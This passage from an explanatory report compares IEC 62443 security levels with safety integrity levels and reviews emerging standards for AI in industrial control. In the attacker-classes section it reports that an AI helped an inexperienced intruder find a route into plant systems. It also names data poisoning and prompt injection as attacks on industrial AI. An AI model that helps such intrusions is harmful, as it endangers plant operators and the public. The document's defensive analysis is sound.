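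Thermos argues that a system can satisfy important security controls and still give unsafe recommendations. He wants suppliers and owners to test the AI under representative plant conditions and against deliberate manipulation, then keep monitoring it after installation. He also wants stronger evidence at each step as the AI moves from giving advice to acting autonomously. Thermos writes for a security-testing company, so he has a commercial interest in more testing, but the gaps he describes are real.

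### What a product certificate covers

Suppliers can have their development process certified under part 4-1 and their products under part 4-2. Cisco says in *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* that it has both kinds of certificate. Medoff, who writes for exida, a seller of such certification, urges buyers in *iec 62443 levels levels and more levels* to consider the maturity of a supplier's development process as well as the product's security level.

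CENELEC's draft would make certificates easier to compare by adding an evaluation method and acceptance criteria for each requirement. An evaluator checks some criteria by simple comparison and others by expert analysis. For an AI server, a certificate could confirm that the server identifies its users, protects its logs and verifies its updates. It wouldn't confirm that the model makes good decisions, because no criterion covers the model's decisions. A company that retrains its model every month would also soon be running a version that the evaluator hadn't examined.

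### Why SL 2 does not mean SIL 2

Security levels (SLs) and safety integrity levels (SILs) use the same numbers but measure different things. A SIL limits a probability of failure, such as the 0.005 for the tank's high-level switch. Dragos describes security levels as qualitative, because they are based on the resources, skills and motivation an attacker would need. An SL 2 rating therefore doesn't give the probability that a gateway will stop an attack.

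A worn switch fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate from the records of similar switches. But an attacker who finds a flaw in a gateway can use it every time, and may share it with others, so the gateway's record of resisting attacks can suddenly become useless for estimating future failures.

Security levels therefore can't be combined the way safety engineers combine failure probabilities. If the switch fails on 0.5% of demands and an independent backup fails on 1%, both fail together on 0.005%, or one in 20,000. But two identical gateways at SL 2 don't add up to SL 4, because the same flaw opens both. Averaging the controller's seven targets gives 2.7, which doesn't identify the weakest protection.

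A safety function may need both a safety integrity level (SIL) and a security level. Braband's *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) describes the safety standard IEC 61508 and the security standard IEC 62443 as only loosely linked. According to a post titled *IEC TR 63069* on a system-safety mailing list, developers of a security filter that protects a SIL 3 safety function would have to follow the safety standard's process for that level and produce nearly 60 documents. Most security developers don't work that way, and a security level for the filter wouldn't supply the missing evidence. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) offers guidance on applying the two standards together, and Belliardi lists a new specification on the subject as still in progress.

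### Whether AI weakens the attacker classes

The scale assumes that an attacker's skills, resources and motivation rise together. A level 2 attacker has generic skills and little motivation, while a level 3 attacker knows control systems and will put in more effort. If AI can supply the knowledge, a person with little money or motivation could attack with skills the standard associates with level 3. A company that chose level 2 because its likely attackers knew nothing about water systems would then have too little protection.

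The Monterrey intrusion supports this argument, because AI identified the link to the industrial systems for an attacker new to operational technology. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that an AI agent solved 94% of the industrial-control challenges in security competitions, although these challenges, unlike real plants, are designed to be solvable.

But the security measures themselves still help against attackers who use AI. A login page stopped the Monterrey intruder, and a company can change the default passwords that helped the models in Booz Allen's laboratory. A second authentication factor or a gateway that accepts only one kind of message hinders even a skilled attacker, whether the skill comes from the attacker's own training or from AI.

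AI mainly weakens the distinction between security levels 2 and 3, which assume attackers with different skills. Levels 3 and 4 assume the same skills and differ in the attacker's resources and motivation. AI can reduce the resources an attacker needs, but it doesn't supply the motivation to spend months on a single target.

The argument is therefore right about the descriptions of attackers, but it doesn't justify abandoning the levels. The water company should no longer choose level 2 because it thinks its attackers lack OT skills. It should assume they can get those skills, and base its targets on the harm an attack could cause and the access it would require. Higher levels won't solve every problem. For example, raising system integrity from level 2 to level 3 adds automatic alerts about altered software, but no protection against false readings that look valid.

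### Standards for AI in industrial control

Standards bodies have begun to address these gaps. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mainly suit AI in office IT, and that owners have to judge how far those standards apply to OT. They point to several documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI TS 104 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general, and ETSI TR 104 048 covers data supply chain security, where IEC 62443 is weakest.

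ISA's November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, describes data poisoning and prompt injection as new forms of attack. It acknowledges that AI lacks clear standards and a well-established assurance regime. It recommends the ISA/IEC 62443 series as a starting point but sets no requirements or security levels for AI. Its position is more cautious than Reynolds's.

ISA (2025) published the technical report ISA-TR62443-2-2-2025 in December. It explains how owners can develop, validate, operate and maintain a security protection scheme, which combines technical measures with working procedures and clear responsibilities. The announcement doesn't mention AI, but a model whose behaviour can change with each retraining needs this kind of regular validation during operation.

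IEC's committee on industrial automation, TC 65, has an ad hoc group on AI, a joint group on AI in functional safety, and a working group on industrial agents. The working group is preparing a new series, IEC 63718, and Belliardi says it needs to consider security and safety from the start. In his personal opinion, security standards for manufacturing that relies heavily on AI are more urgent than the corresponding safety standards, and further behind. New editions of parts 3-3 and 4-2 of IEC 62443 are also in progress, so the committee could add requirements for learned models.

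EU law already covers some attacks that IEC 62443 leaves out. The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Such a system needs appropriate protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead it. The tank's controller might qualify, because its failure could endanger people's health. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so suppliers should check which date is in force. The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more broadly. It has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. CENELEC wrote its draft to support compliance with that act.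 For AI, suppliers face three overlapping documents: the draft European standard prEN 18282, ETSI's EN 304 223 and the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found no published mapping between them or to the AI Act, so suppliers may have to work out themselves which evidence satisfies each document.
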